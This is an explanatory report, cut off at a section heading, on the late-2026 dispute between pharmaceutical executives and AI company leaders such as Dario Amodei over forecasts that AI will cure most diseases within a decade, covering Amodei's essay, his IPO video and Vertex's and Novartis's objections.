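# The dispute between drugmakers and AI companies over whether AI will cure most diseases within a decade (November 2026)

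## What did the Wall Street Journal report, and how did the argument unfold?

In November 2026 several senior drug-company executives publicly rejected the prediction that artificial intelligence will cure most human diseases within about a decade. The most prominent advocate of that prediction is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI division, has also spoken of reaching an "end of disease" within ten years, as Shrivastav recalled at the height of the argument in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* The dispute is over how soon AI can lead to treatments that make patients better, since hardly anyone involved denies that it helps researchers.

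### The Journal's article

The Wall Street Journal published an article collecting the executives' doubts in the first days of November. *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026), a summary on the Chinese financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), credits the Journal and reports remarks by three people. Eastmoney posted it at 15:19 Beijing time on 5 November, shortly after 2 a.m. in New York, so the Journal had published by then.

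Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said it was wrong to claim that AI will cure 90% of human diseases, and that about 50 AI firms had analysed Vertex's compounds without producing a usable drug. Pascal Soriot, chief executive of AstraZeneca, said that disease and biology are complicated and that talk of AI curing cancer may be premature. George Yancopoulos, president and chief scientific officer of Regeneron, said that AI will not miraculously appear and tell researchers what to do, and will not turn 15 years into five. Leiden rejected the forecast outright, while Soriot objected to haste and Yancopoulos to the idea that AI could compress the years of work. These remarks are paraphrased from a Chinese translation, so their wording is less certain than their meaning.

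Leiden also used a stronger phrase, "complete BS", which much of the later coverage repeated. Another Chinese financial site, JRJ, printed it in translation on the morning of 5 November. According to 金融界's *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说* (2026), Leiden was referring to Amodei's claim in September that curing most human diseases in five to ten years is actually possible. The article does not name the Journal, and it carries a notice that AI generated it from third-party data, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But it was published at 10:33 in Beijing, which was the evening of 4 November in New York, so Leiden cannot have been answering the video for investors in which Amodei repeated his forecast six days later.

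Yancopoulos's 15 years presumably cover the whole path from an idea to a medicine. Researchers first choose a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. They find a compound that acts on it, then alter and test the compound until they have a version worth developing, called a drug candidate. In preclinical testing, they use laboratory and animal experiments to look for harm and signs of an effect before any person takes the candidate. Human testing usually has three phases. In phase 1, a small group of people take the candidate so that doctors can check its safety and choose a dose. In phase 2, patients with the disease take it, and researchers look for the first evidence of benefit. Phase 3 tries to confirm the benefit in larger groups, usually by comparing the candidate with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then submits its results to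 a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration, and the regulator decides whether the drug can be sold. A candidate can fail at any of these points. A forecast of cures by a certain date is therefore also a forecast about human testing, including the time doctors need to observe how the drug affects patients.

### What came before it

Drugmakers had voiced doubts well before November. Fortune's *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (2026), published in March, contrasted technology companies' hopes with the doubts of Eli Lilly's chief executive, David Ricks.

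In July, CTech's *Anthropic wants to disrupt drug discovery* reported that Anthropic had begun an internal effort to discover new drugs with its models, while also preparing for a possible initial public offering. Until then, the company had mainly supplied tools to drugmakers. It was now also a possible competitor, which is relevant to what either side said afterwards.

Amodei himself sounded wary in August. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* quotes a post in which he called the promise that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and added that most people think it deceptive. He wrote that what would work "is actually curing cancer". He agreed that it was fair to criticize AI companies, including his own, for not yet delivering on their big promises. In the same month, The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* reported on scientists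 who doubted the cure forecasts. The reporter's sources were not all hostile to the field. The article opens with Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies AI in health care and considers himself a "superfan" of Hassabis.

In August, Amodei complained that the promise of AI cures had become a cliché because no results stood behind it. On 23 September he made the promise again, this time with a result to show. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported his prediction that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, which he made after Claude discovered a molecular machine that may represent a new mechanism for editing genes. The finding was about molecules, however, and nobody had yet treated a patient with it.

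### The smoking remark

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, joined the argument on 11 October, between Amodei's September statement and the Journal's article. He said on the CBS programme *Face the Nation* that many AI researchers had taken up smoking to show their colleagues "how much they believe in AI". The presenter, Margaret Brennan, replied that this made no sense. Sankar explained that a person who is certain that AI will cure cancer can smoke without fearing the disease, and by smoking shows colleagues that "my chips are all in". Gruber (2026) reproduces the exchange from the CBS transcript in *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking*.

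Sankar does not seem to have been joking. He presented the story as a symptom of a "mass psychosis" in Silicon Valley, where, he said, the people building AI had made a god of artificial general intelligence, meaning a computer that reasons at least as well as a human. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir's CTO claims AI researchers are smoking*, reported that in the same interview he called effective altruism, a movement with many followers among people who work on AI safety, a "millenarian doomsday cult". The smoking story supported his attack on the movement, which is a reason to ask for evidence that it is true.

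Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Sankar cited no evidence and that it was unclear how many researchers smoke for any such reason. Gruber, who hoped the story was true, pointed out that Sankar had named nobody. The closest support is a September *Business Insider* report, which Quiroz-Gutierrez also describes, about startup founders who had taken up smoking, partly because it helped them to network. One of them, Avi Schiffmann, whose company Friend makes a wearable AI device, told the outlet that by the time a smoker gets lung cancer "our AI robots are supposed to have cured that". But this was a joke from a device maker, and nobody has shown that smoking for this reason is a custom among AI researchers. Even if it were, it would have little bearing on Amodei's timetable, because lung cancer usually takes decades to develop and a young smoker who trusts in AI is counting on a cure by a much later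 date than 2036.

The remark probably played no part in the Journal's article, since neither of the two Chinese accounts from 5 November, by 东方财富网 and 金融界, mentions smoking. A week later, TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) alluded to it, joking that the doctors' verdict on Amodei's video would disappoint the researchers who had started to smoke.

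### "Relics of the past"

The video was part of the roadshow for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), in which a company's leaders present the business to potential investors before selling its shares to the public for the first time. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) dates both the video and the start of Anthropic's marketing to 10 November. The video runs to about 42 minutes, but nearly all the attention went to a single sentence. Amodei named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness and said that they "will be relics of the past", and that this would take, "I think, less than a decade". He added that humanity could enter "an age of miracles" if "we do this right". He linked the promise to Anthropic's reputation for caution, saying that society would trust the company that handles the risks of AI properly to deliver the benefits.

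This was the boldest version of the forecast so far. In September Amodei had said it was possible to cure most diseases in five to ten years. Now he named four of the most common and difficult groups of illnesses and said what will happen, qualified only by "I think". Anthropic's seven co-founders were more careful in their letter to investors, which Constantin quotes. They wrote that AI would speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" a list of diseases, and could bring cures "within reach", but they gave no date in those passages.

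An essay that Amodei published in October 2024 was more careful still. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay's timeline depended on the arrival of what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system better than top human experts in most fields, and that the essay described a different goal for each of the four diseases. In the video he used one loose phrase for all four. Smallpox is a relic of the past because nobody catches it any more, but a disease that doctors can control with daily pills is still present. Some reporters chose a milder reading. EconoTimes took Amodei to mean that the four diseases would no longer be major unsolved medical challenges, and Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, wrote "could help cure" where Amodei had said "will be".

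Most listeners took him literally. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. *Business Insider* collected further objections from doctors on 11 November, Constantin reports. Most of the medical critics did not dismiss AI. According to TechSpot, some granted that it could play an important role against cancer and Alzheimer's, and based their objection on the length of the trials that any cure would need.

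The response on X was mostly mockery. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, collected examples on 12 November in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026). Just before the video appeared, he had explained in an essay why he would not buy Anthropic's shares. One post with the clip had about 2.45 million views by the time he wrote about the response. Marcus himself objected that cancer is more than one disease, so eradicating it will take longer than a decade, and he called a cure for mental illness on this schedule "absolute fantasy".

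Marcus and several of the people he quoted compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, whom a jury convicted of defrauding investors. The virologist Angela Rasmussen posted a parody of the Theranos sales pitch. Holmes and Amodei both made a large medical promise to people with money to invest, but the comparison is weak on fraud. Holmes told investors that a machine already worked when it did not. Amodei made a prediction, which may turn out badly wrong even if he deceived no one about the present.

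Shrivastav's account of 11 November obscured the order of events. It quoted the video first and then reported that Leiden had dismissed "these projections" as "complete BS", so a reader would naturally conclude that Leiden had watched the video. He had rejected the more modest September version, and he would probably have thought no better of the later one.

### Who had something to gain

Critics also objected to the claim being made in an IPO pitch. Rami Elghandour, a biotech executive, said that making such statements there reeked "of desperation". A company has an incentive to make them before selling shares, because investors price a share by the profits they expect, and a company that ended four of the world's most common kinds of illness could make enormous profits. A higher price brings the company more money for each share it sells and makes the founders' own holdings more valuable.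 The offering has since gone ahead, reportedly as the largest in history, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The magazine called Amodei's claims doubtful on their face, because no algorithm can remove the need to test drugs in people.

Amodei had made a version of the forecast in October 2024, long before the roadshow, and other AI leaders with no shares to sell that week were making similar claims, so the offering does not explain where the forecast came from. TechSpot reported that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had said a few days earlier that AI would make significant strides in treating disease over the next 12 to 18 months and might eventually make death a choice. The offering may help explain why the tone changed from a conditional argument in an essay to a flat "will be" in front of investors. The September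 statement falls between the two, since Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares by then.

The drugmakers also had interests at stake. If AI companies could produce medicines by themselves, firms like Vertex might be worth less, and Anthropic had just begun to try. Leiden also had his own method to recommend. On 22 November Fortune published a commentary in which he explained how Vertex had achieved a success rate of over 70% in drug trials, compared with 10% to 20% for the industry.

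Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drugmaker Novartis, also objected to the forecast. Rivalry is a poor explanation for his objection, because he sits on Anthropic's board of directors and had reason to want the forecast to be right. On 24 November the Israeli news site ynet reported his view under the headline claim that AI will not cure cancer within a decade. His reason, according to קאהאן (2026), in *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*, is that we understand only about 5% of what goes on in the human body.

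## Why do AI company leaders expect cures within a decade?

Amodei was already familiar with the problem Narasimhan raised, that people understand only a small part of the human body. He had worked in biology and neuroscience before moving to AI, and the protein data he collected were noisy and full of gaps. In his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he accepted that biologists lack good data on a very complicated system, and took this as a reason to expect a great deal from AI. He reasoned that if ignorance holds medicine back, AI could supply a very large number of excellent researchers, who should be able to reduce it quickly.

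Amodei also has a personal reason to care about speed. Fortune (2025) reported that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later. Amodei came to see AI as the only way to solve problems he felt were "beyond human scale", such as those of biology.

### What he means by powerful AI

In the essay, Amodei assumes that someone has built powerful AI and asks what would happen over the following five to ten years. He defines this as a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology. It can do whatever a person can do at a computer, such as ordering materials or telling laboratory staff which experiment to run, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times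 human speed, and the copies can pursue separate projects or collaborate on one. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei argues that such a country could speed up medical research only where a shortage of intelligence is slowing it. He borrows the idea from economics, and gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He rejects both the view that powerful AI would solve every problem within days and the view that it would add very little because data and social institutions limit the pace of progress.

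Amodei himself lists many obstacles. Biological processes take a fixed amount of time, so an experiment on bacteria may take days or weeks, one on animals months, and one on people years or even decades. Clean data are scarce because thousands of other processes in the body obscure the effect a researcher wants to measure. The body's chemistry is so interconnected that it is hard to change one part predictably. Human institutions add further delay, above all through legal requirements on clinical trials, some of which Amodei considers unnecessary. He expects these obstacles to limit AI most at the start. He thinks AI would find ways around many of them over time, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals.

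In his essay, Amodei had therefore already conceded much of what the drugmakers said in November, including Soriot's point that biology is complicated. He and the drugmakers disagree about how much progress is possible despite the complications, and he has a specific argument for his estimate.

### Why ten times faster

Amodei has in mind an AI that works as a "virtual biologist" and does nearly everything a human biologist does, including inventing new ways to measure things. Such a system could produce better data as well as analyse existing data. Many biologists think of AI only as a tool for analysing data, and doubt that it can do much when the data are poor. Amodei calls this the most common misconception about his view.

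He then argues that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. He guesses that major discoveries come about once a year and account for more than half of that progress. Most of them are tools. CRISPR lets researchers edit genes in living organisms, genome sequencing lets them read DNA cheaply, and CAR-T therapy reprograms a patient's own immune cells to attack a disease such as leukaemia. These tools are valuable because researchers can use them on many problems, including ones their inventors never considered.

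Amodei gives several reasons to think that these discoveries depend more on talent than on long experiments or huge budgets, and so that more intelligence would speed them up. The same people often make more than one of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but by his account it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could edit genes in general. Successful projects often began as small efforts that few people thought promising. And many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so different teams could work towards them at the same time.

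From this Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster. Over five to ten years, that would give 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He does not predict a faster rate because some experiments have to be done in sequence. If a treatment needs six rounds of animal tests, each lasting six months and designed from the results of the one before, the tests take three years however many copies of the AI work on them, although the copies could run a thousand such projects at the same time. He is therefore open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in a decade, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year.

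Amodei says in a footnote that an AI that can do all this would probably also build a still better AI. He expects this to change his estimate less than one might imagine, because each addition of intelligence helps less than the last.

The evidence for the tenfold figure is weak. Amodei presents it as a guess, and he bases it on discoveries that succeeded. For every small, neglected project that changed biology, there may have been hundreds that were neglected for good reason, and nobody has counted them. Scientists who make several discoveries may do so because of skill, but also because they have a good laboratory or because their first success brought funding.

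The more serious difficulty is turning discoveries into treatments for patients. Amodei holds that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows from" the major discoveries. His favourite example, the CRISPR method for editing genes, allows a rough check. Researchers published the method in 2012, and regulators first approved a medicine based on it in late 2023. The medicine was Casgevy, a treatment for inherited blood disorders that Vertex, Leiden's company, developed with CRISPR Therapeutics. About 25 of the roughly 36 years between the first sighting of CRISPR in bacteria and the medicine passed because no one had thought of using it to edit genes, which supports Amodei. But the 11 years after that idea would alone take up his whole decade. Researchers spent some of that time on laboratory work that AI could speed up, and some waiting to see how patients did. Amodei thinks the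 second part could shrink too, to about a year of testing in total, because drugs that work very well need shorter trials.

### What he expected for each disease

The essay lists what a compressed century might bring. Amodei says the list "is not based on any rigorous methodology" and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. It is still much more specific than the video for investors, and its claims about several diseases are more modest.

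For cancer, he thinks that reductions of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible", though some rare and difficult cancers may persist. He argues that ordinary science is already on track to eliminate most cancer this century, because cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for decades. But a rate that falls by 2% a year is 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100, and it takes almost 150 years to fall by 95%. Even if the decline became ten times faster, about a third of today's death rate would remain after five years and about an eighth after ten. Some of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which faster research cannot repeat.

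Amodei expects Alzheimer's disease to become preventable. He believes that researchers have failed so far because they lack the tools to find its cause, and that simple measures may be enough to prevent it once they know the cause. But he warns that existing damage may be very difficult to reverse. Even if all the essay's predictions came true, many people who already had the disease would probably still have it.

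Amodei groups heart disease with diabetes, obesity and autoimmune diseases in a general category for which he predicts "improved treatment". He considers most of these easier than cancer, and points out that deaths from heart disease have already fallen by more than half. He is bolder about mental illness, and thinks most of it is probably curable, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction. He adds that he is not an expert in psychiatric disease, and that conditions in which the brain's structure differs may be harder to treat.

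He also expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, effective cures for most genetic diseases, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He bases the last prediction on the near doubling of life expectancy in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. As he admits, life expectancy rose mostly because fewer children died. The rise is therefore weak evidence that medicine can slow ageing in adults.

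### How the forecast changed

Amodei repeated the forecast many times after 2024, usually in a sentence or two and with varying conditions. At Davos in January 2025, he said human lifespans could double in as little as five to ten years "if we really get this AI stuff right", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025, he gave a version closer to the essay, saying that if AI could work with the best scientists, medicine might advance ten times faster and fit a century of progress into five to ten years. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) recalled the interview in *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), when the investor video came out.

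Amodei's post of 15 August 2026, in which he called the promise to cure cancer a cliché, was about public trust and contained no forecast (passage quoted in Willison, 2026). He wrote that distrust of companies and governments goes back decades, and that he did not believe "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would overcome it. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) adds that he saw "early glimmers" of what could be incredible results in biology, and that he vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments. Even real cures might not be enough to win trust. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's reply that the drug industry constantly delivers advances and is still among the least trusted of all.

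The forecast was back in the news within two weeks. On 28 August, The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) cited a "recent post" in which Amodei said AI could help cure most human diseases in five to ten years. The article does not quote or date the post, so the reporter may have combined the August remarks with the older essay. The September statement is better documented. Amodei made it while sharing the news that Claude had helped find a new enzyme system. According to 新浪网's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina, he said that curing most diseases in five to ten years sounds hard but may be possible if AI is applied at every stage of biomedical research and development. That condition is demanding because the later stages include clinical trials.

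| Date and occasion | What Amodei forecast | Condition | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, essay (Amodei) | 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress in 5 to 10 years | Powerful AI exists and things go well | When powerful AI arrives |
| January 2025, Davos (PYMNTS) | Lifespans could double in as little as 5 to 10 years | "if we really get this AI stuff right" | Apparently at once |
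| November 2025, *60 Minutes* (凤凰网) | A century of medical progress in 5 to 10 years | AI can work with the best scientists | When AI can do so |
| 15 August 2026, post on X (Willison) | None: "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer" | None | No clock |
| 23 September 2026, post (新浪网) | Curing most diseases in 5 to 10 years may be possible | AI is applied at every stage of research and development | Apparently at once |
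| 10 November 2026, investor video (Constantin) | Four groups of diseases "will be relics of the past" in "less than a decade" | None in that sentence | At once |

Amodei's end date has hardly changed. In the essay he thought that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and he imagined his list coming true 7 to 12 years after writing, between 2031 and 2036. The September statement gives the same years. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036, so the forecast he gave investors was no faster than the optimistic version of the old one.

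In Amodei's essay, if powerful AI is five years late, the cures can be five years late too and the forecast still stands. In the video, the date no longer depends on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei may think it is nearly here. In January 2026 he wrote that it might arrive in as little as one to two years, as Fortune (2026) reported, and counting from there gives a range of 2032 to 2038 for the cures. The video's promise of cures before the end of 2036 leaves out the last two years of that range. But anyone will be able to check the new forecast, which is an advantage over the essay's.

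The list of diseases also changed. In the letter to investors that Constantin quotes, Anthropic's founders named cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. In the video, Amodei left out the genetic and infectious diseases, about which he had made some of the strongest predictions in the essay, and added mental illness, on which he had said he was not an expert.

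He made the forecast with the fewest caveats in a video meant to sell shares, which is also hard to reconcile with the essay he had written two years earlier. In it he wrote that Anthropic said little about the benefits of AI partly because companies that do so can sound like propagandists, and that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting what you have a stake in.

### Hassabis and Altman

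Hassabis made a similar forecast, but his argument starts from AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take a researcher years. DeepMind released predictions for about 200 million proteins in 2022, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Drugs usually act by attaching to a protein, so knowing its shape gives researchers a better idea of what might attach to it.

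Demis Hassabis told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that designing a drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the years to months or even weeks. Isomorphic Labs, which he founded in 2021, is trying to do this. Asked about the end of disease, he said it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so", and that he saw no reason why it should not happen (quoted in Topol, 2026). Counted from the interview, the decade ends in about 2035, a year before Amodei's. But Hassabis hedged the timing with "maybe" and "or so", and he said the end of disease was within reach, not that it was certain.

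Hassabis's longer-term aim is a virtual cell, a computer simulation accurate enough for researchers to test ideas on before they go to the laboratory. This would directly address the slowness of experiments, which would still limit Amodei's millions of AI biologists. But Hassabis has described it as a project of about ten years, and if it takes that long, it can do little for patients before the decade is over.

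AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can solve a biology problem that people had failed to solve for decades. Amodei cites it too, though he notes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow field. The problem suited AI unusually well because DeepMind could train on well over 100,000 protein shapes that laboratories had determined over half a century, and anyone could check a new prediction against a measured shape. Alzheimer's researchers have no comparable collection of solved cases, because nobody has cured the disease.

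Articles about AI and cures often mention Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, alongside the other two. In his best-known statement, from a September 2025 blog post that Transformer quotes, he wrote, "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Ten gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The statement is hardly a forecast, because it gives no date and is mainly about computing power.

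### What "most diseases" could mean

Amodei's September statement was about most diseases, so its meaning depends heavily on how one counts them. The US National Institutes of Health estimates that there are about 10,000 rare diseases and that only about 5% have an approved treatment. If each disease counts equally, most diseases are rare ones with no approved treatment, let alone a cure.

Most deaths, however, come from a few causes. The World Health Organization estimated that 68 million people died in 2021, and that the ten leading causes accounted for 57% of the deaths. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries starve the heart of blood, caused 13%, or about nine million. Curing 6,000 rare diseases would remove most of the diseases on the list but have little effect on what people in general die of, while ending ischaemic heart disease, a single entry, would prevent millions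 of deaths a year.

The two readings also require different research. Most rare diseases are genetic, and many come from a fault in a single gene, so one safe and adaptable method of editing genes might work for hundreds or thousands of them. The enzyme system that Claude helped to find is relevant to this reading if it turns out to work as an editing tool. Heart disease, most cancers and most mental illness have many causes, and a better gene editor would probably do less for them. The enzyme discovery is therefore much weaker evidence for Amodei's November claim about four named groups than for his September claim about "most diseases".

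### What scientists and supporters replied

In August The Information used the phrase "false prophets" in a headline to sum up the scientists' view of the AI leaders. Amodei had already complained in the essay about company heads who talk about the future of AI like prophets leading people to salvation, and said he wanted to avoid doing the same.

Topol, the self-described "superfan" of Hassabis, told The Information that Hassabis had provided a blurb for his book *Super Agers*. In his own essay, Topol calls the potential of medical AI vast but says that its use faces substantial challenges, including biased systems, the privacy and security of patients' data, and the rules for approving AI and paying for it. These problems arise in clinics and hospitals, after the research is over. Amodei spends little time on that stage because he believes that medicine has an unusually good record of putting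 its inventions to use. Drugs do have such a record, at least in rich countries, but it is less clear that the same is true of AI systems that advise doctors or handle patients' records.

Others in the technology industry also hope that AI will defeat disease, but expect it to take much longer. Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, said that AI may help conquer cancer within the lifetimes of people alive today, 凤凰网 reported. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan founded the research organization Biohub to help cure, prevent or manage all diseases, and managing a disease is a much easier goal than curing it. In a conversation with Topol, published as Biohub's *Building Tools to Accelerate Science with Medscape’s Dr. Eric Topol*, the founders' side conceded that even 2050 might be too ambitious, and hoped for a lot of progress by the end of the century. A ten-year forecast is thus at the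 optimistic end even among people who have put large sums into the same hope.

Supporters are divided over the objection that AI lacks good data. Amodei argues that AI will run the experiments that produce the data. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's sympathetic response to Amodei's essay, examines the bottlenecks that would slow this down. According to Webull's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*, Simo expects AI to transform treatment but argues that in many areas the lack of the right biological data is a larger bottleneck than regulation. Her health-data company works on supplying such data, so she has an interest in this argument. She is most hopeful about cancer, because decades of investment have produced large collections of genetic data, images and patient outcomes, while much of this does not yet exist for complex chronic diseases.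 Amodei, by contrast, expected cancer to be the hardest disease on his list to eliminate completely, and most chronic diseases to be easier.

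## Why do drugmakers doubt it while investing in AI themselves?

Simo blames missing data for much of the delay in bringing AI to medicine, and several drugmakers would agree. Jeff Leiden's doubts came more directly from Vertex's own attempts to use AI, which had produced no drug.

### Vertex and the 50 AI firms

The 50 or so AI firms analysed a dataset of about 10,000 Vertex compounds. According to 金融界, Leiden added that AI does not work at all by itself and that companies that say otherwise are wrong, at least in the experience of Vertex, which had looked at most of them. Shrivastav likewise wrote that no firm had "independently produced a viable drug". Leiden seems to have meant that AI cannot make a drug without human scientists, which leaves open how much it can help them.

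It is unclear from these accounts when the firms did the work, what kind of AI they used, what Vertex asked them to do, and what it would have accepted as usable. Picking the best of 10,000 existing compounds is a different job from using the data on them to design a new one. Vertex is unlikely to have tried 50 firms in a single year, so some of them probably used models that are now well out of date.

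How much the firms' failure shows also depends on how many drugs they should have expected to find. An old industry rule of thumb is that chemists examine 5,000 to 10,000 compounds for each one that becomes an approved medicine. By that rule, a set of 10,000 would yield one or two medicines on average, and some sets would yield none. At one in 10,000, the chance of none is about 37%. If Vertex's set contained none, all 50 firms failed for the same reason, and their failures count as only one piece of evidence. Vertex's own chemists had presumably already looked for the best compounds, too. But by a usable drug, Leiden may have meant only a compound worth developing. Many more compounds meet that standard than win approval, so the firms' failure would then count for more.

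Vertex knows how to judge a drug candidate and would have profited from a good one, so its verdict on the firms deserves some weight. The verdict suggests that many of them promised more than they could do. It is much weaker evidence about the AI systems of late 2026, and weaker still about those of 2036. Amodei's forecast depends on AI that can order new experiments. But as far as anyone outside Vertex can tell, the firms had a fixed set of data, and even an excellent human chemist might have got nothing from it.

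### How Vertex picks its targets

Leiden's explanation of why drugs fail makes the test look even less relevant. Leiden (2026) writes in *Here's how we got our drug-trial success rate over 70%* that Vertex had spent two decades on 20 research programmes by the time he joined in 2009. They produced one breakthrough product, which a competitor's better drug made obsolete two and a half years later. When Vertex asked why drug development fails so often, it found that scientists had usually made a compound that hit its target, but had chosen the wrong target.

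Vertex then restricted itself to what Leiden calls a "sandbox", a small group of diseases whose targets genetics or pharmacology has already validated. Genetic validation means, roughly, that people born with a change in the relevant gene get the disease or escape it, which shows that the target matters in humans. Pharmacological validation means that an earlier drug has acted on the target and changed the course of the disease. Leiden applies the same limit to acquisitions, and says Vertex turns down fascinating science that falls outside it. Cystic fibrosis is the best example. Faults in a single gene cause the disease, and Vertex has developed five medicines that act on the protein this gene encodes.

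The 70% is Vertex's own figure. The headline compares it with 10% to 20% for the industry, which suggests that it is the share of candidates entering human trials that win approval. But Leiden also writes that more than 90% of drugs entering clinical development fail, which would put the industry's success rate below 10%. The number of drugs behind the 70% must be small. BioCentury's *Beating the odds by sticking to the serial strategy* counts eight drugs that Vertex has launched since 2011. If those were all its successes, a rate just over 70% would mean about 11 candidates, and three more failures would have lowered it to 57%. The candidates' outcomes were also not independent, since success with one cystic fibrosis drug made success with the next more likely.

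Still, a company that does several times better than its competitors has probably learned something they haven't. If Leiden is right about what that is, the skill is mainly in choosing the disease and the target. That would weaken the case for AI firms that only design molecules, because they are improving a step that already works fairly well. The same argument would apply even if one of the 50 had succeeded.

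Leiden's argument is more compatible with Amodei's view than Leiden seems to allow. Choosing a target requires knowing what causes a disease, and Amodei expects AI to make this kind of discovery. An AI that could validate new targets would enlarge Leiden's sandbox. Validation, though, depends on evidence from people, either their genes and medical histories or their response to earlier drugs. AI can search existing records, but somebody has to collect the rest of the evidence from patients. David Altshuler, Vertex's chief scientist, told BioCentury in a conversation about AI and the causes of disease that the fundamentals of picking targets have not changed.

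Vertex also reached its success rate partly by avoiding difficult diseases. That is sensible for a company, but it cannot end most disease. Amodei's list includes Alzheimer's, whose cause researchers still dispute, and a company following Leiden's rules would have good reason to avoid most ideas for treating it.

### How much do we need to understand?

Vas Narasimhan of Novartis gave his figure, that we understand 5% of the body, in a Financial Times interview published on 23 November. *Novartis vd* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that he contrasted the body with computer code and language. People understand much more of how those work, so AI models can learn and predict them much better. A model trained on a small and patchy record of biology will often be wrong about what a new drug will do.

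Narasimhan also said that the technology industry approaches the problem with an engineering mindset, according to *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期* (赵, 2026). *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) has an example of that mindset in its headline, which says that nobody would want to fly in an aeroplane designed by hand, "but all of our drugs are designed like that". Engineers can design an aeroplane on a computer because they know every part and the equations that govern the air around it. Nobody has a list of the body's parts that is nearly as complete, or equations that predict how a patient will respond to a new compound.

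The 5% is an impression rather than a measurement, since calculating it would require knowing how much there is to understand in total. Rich Law, one of the critics whose posts Marcus collected, said that data exist for less than 1% of biology. David Ricks of Eli Lilly called the map of biology "still largely a blank page". These people agree that the share is small, and the numbers mean little beyond that.

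A small share does not rule out cures. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody worked out how it relieves pain until 1971. But understanding a disease does not guarantee a cure either. Scientists traced sickle-cell disease to abnormal haemoglobin in 1949, and regulators first approved Casgevy, Vertex's gene-editing treatment for it, 74 years later. The cause was among the best understood in medicine throughout, but researchers lacked a safe way to act on it.

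Amodei and Narasimhan agree about how much we don't know. Narasimhan told the Financial Times that he disagrees with the AI industry about how long it will take to fill the gaps. Neither of them has a good way to estimate this. Amodei's tenfold speed-up is a guess, and Narasimhan can't infer a slow pace from his 5% figure without knowing how fast that share could grow.

The state of the existing data gives Narasimhan some support. In September, *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) discussed a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that called the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". Primack and Rychlewski trace much of the problem to data about cells, which are sometimes too sparse and more often too messy. Derek Lowe, who writes about drug discovery, said that nobody knows how to clean up the messy data for AI to use, and that "we don't even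 know if it can be" done. If he is right, running more experiments of the same kind would not help much, however quickly AI ran them. The new ways of measuring that Amodei expects AI to invent might help, but he is predicting what future systems will do, and drugmakers have to decide what to do with the ones they can buy now.

### Ricks on language models

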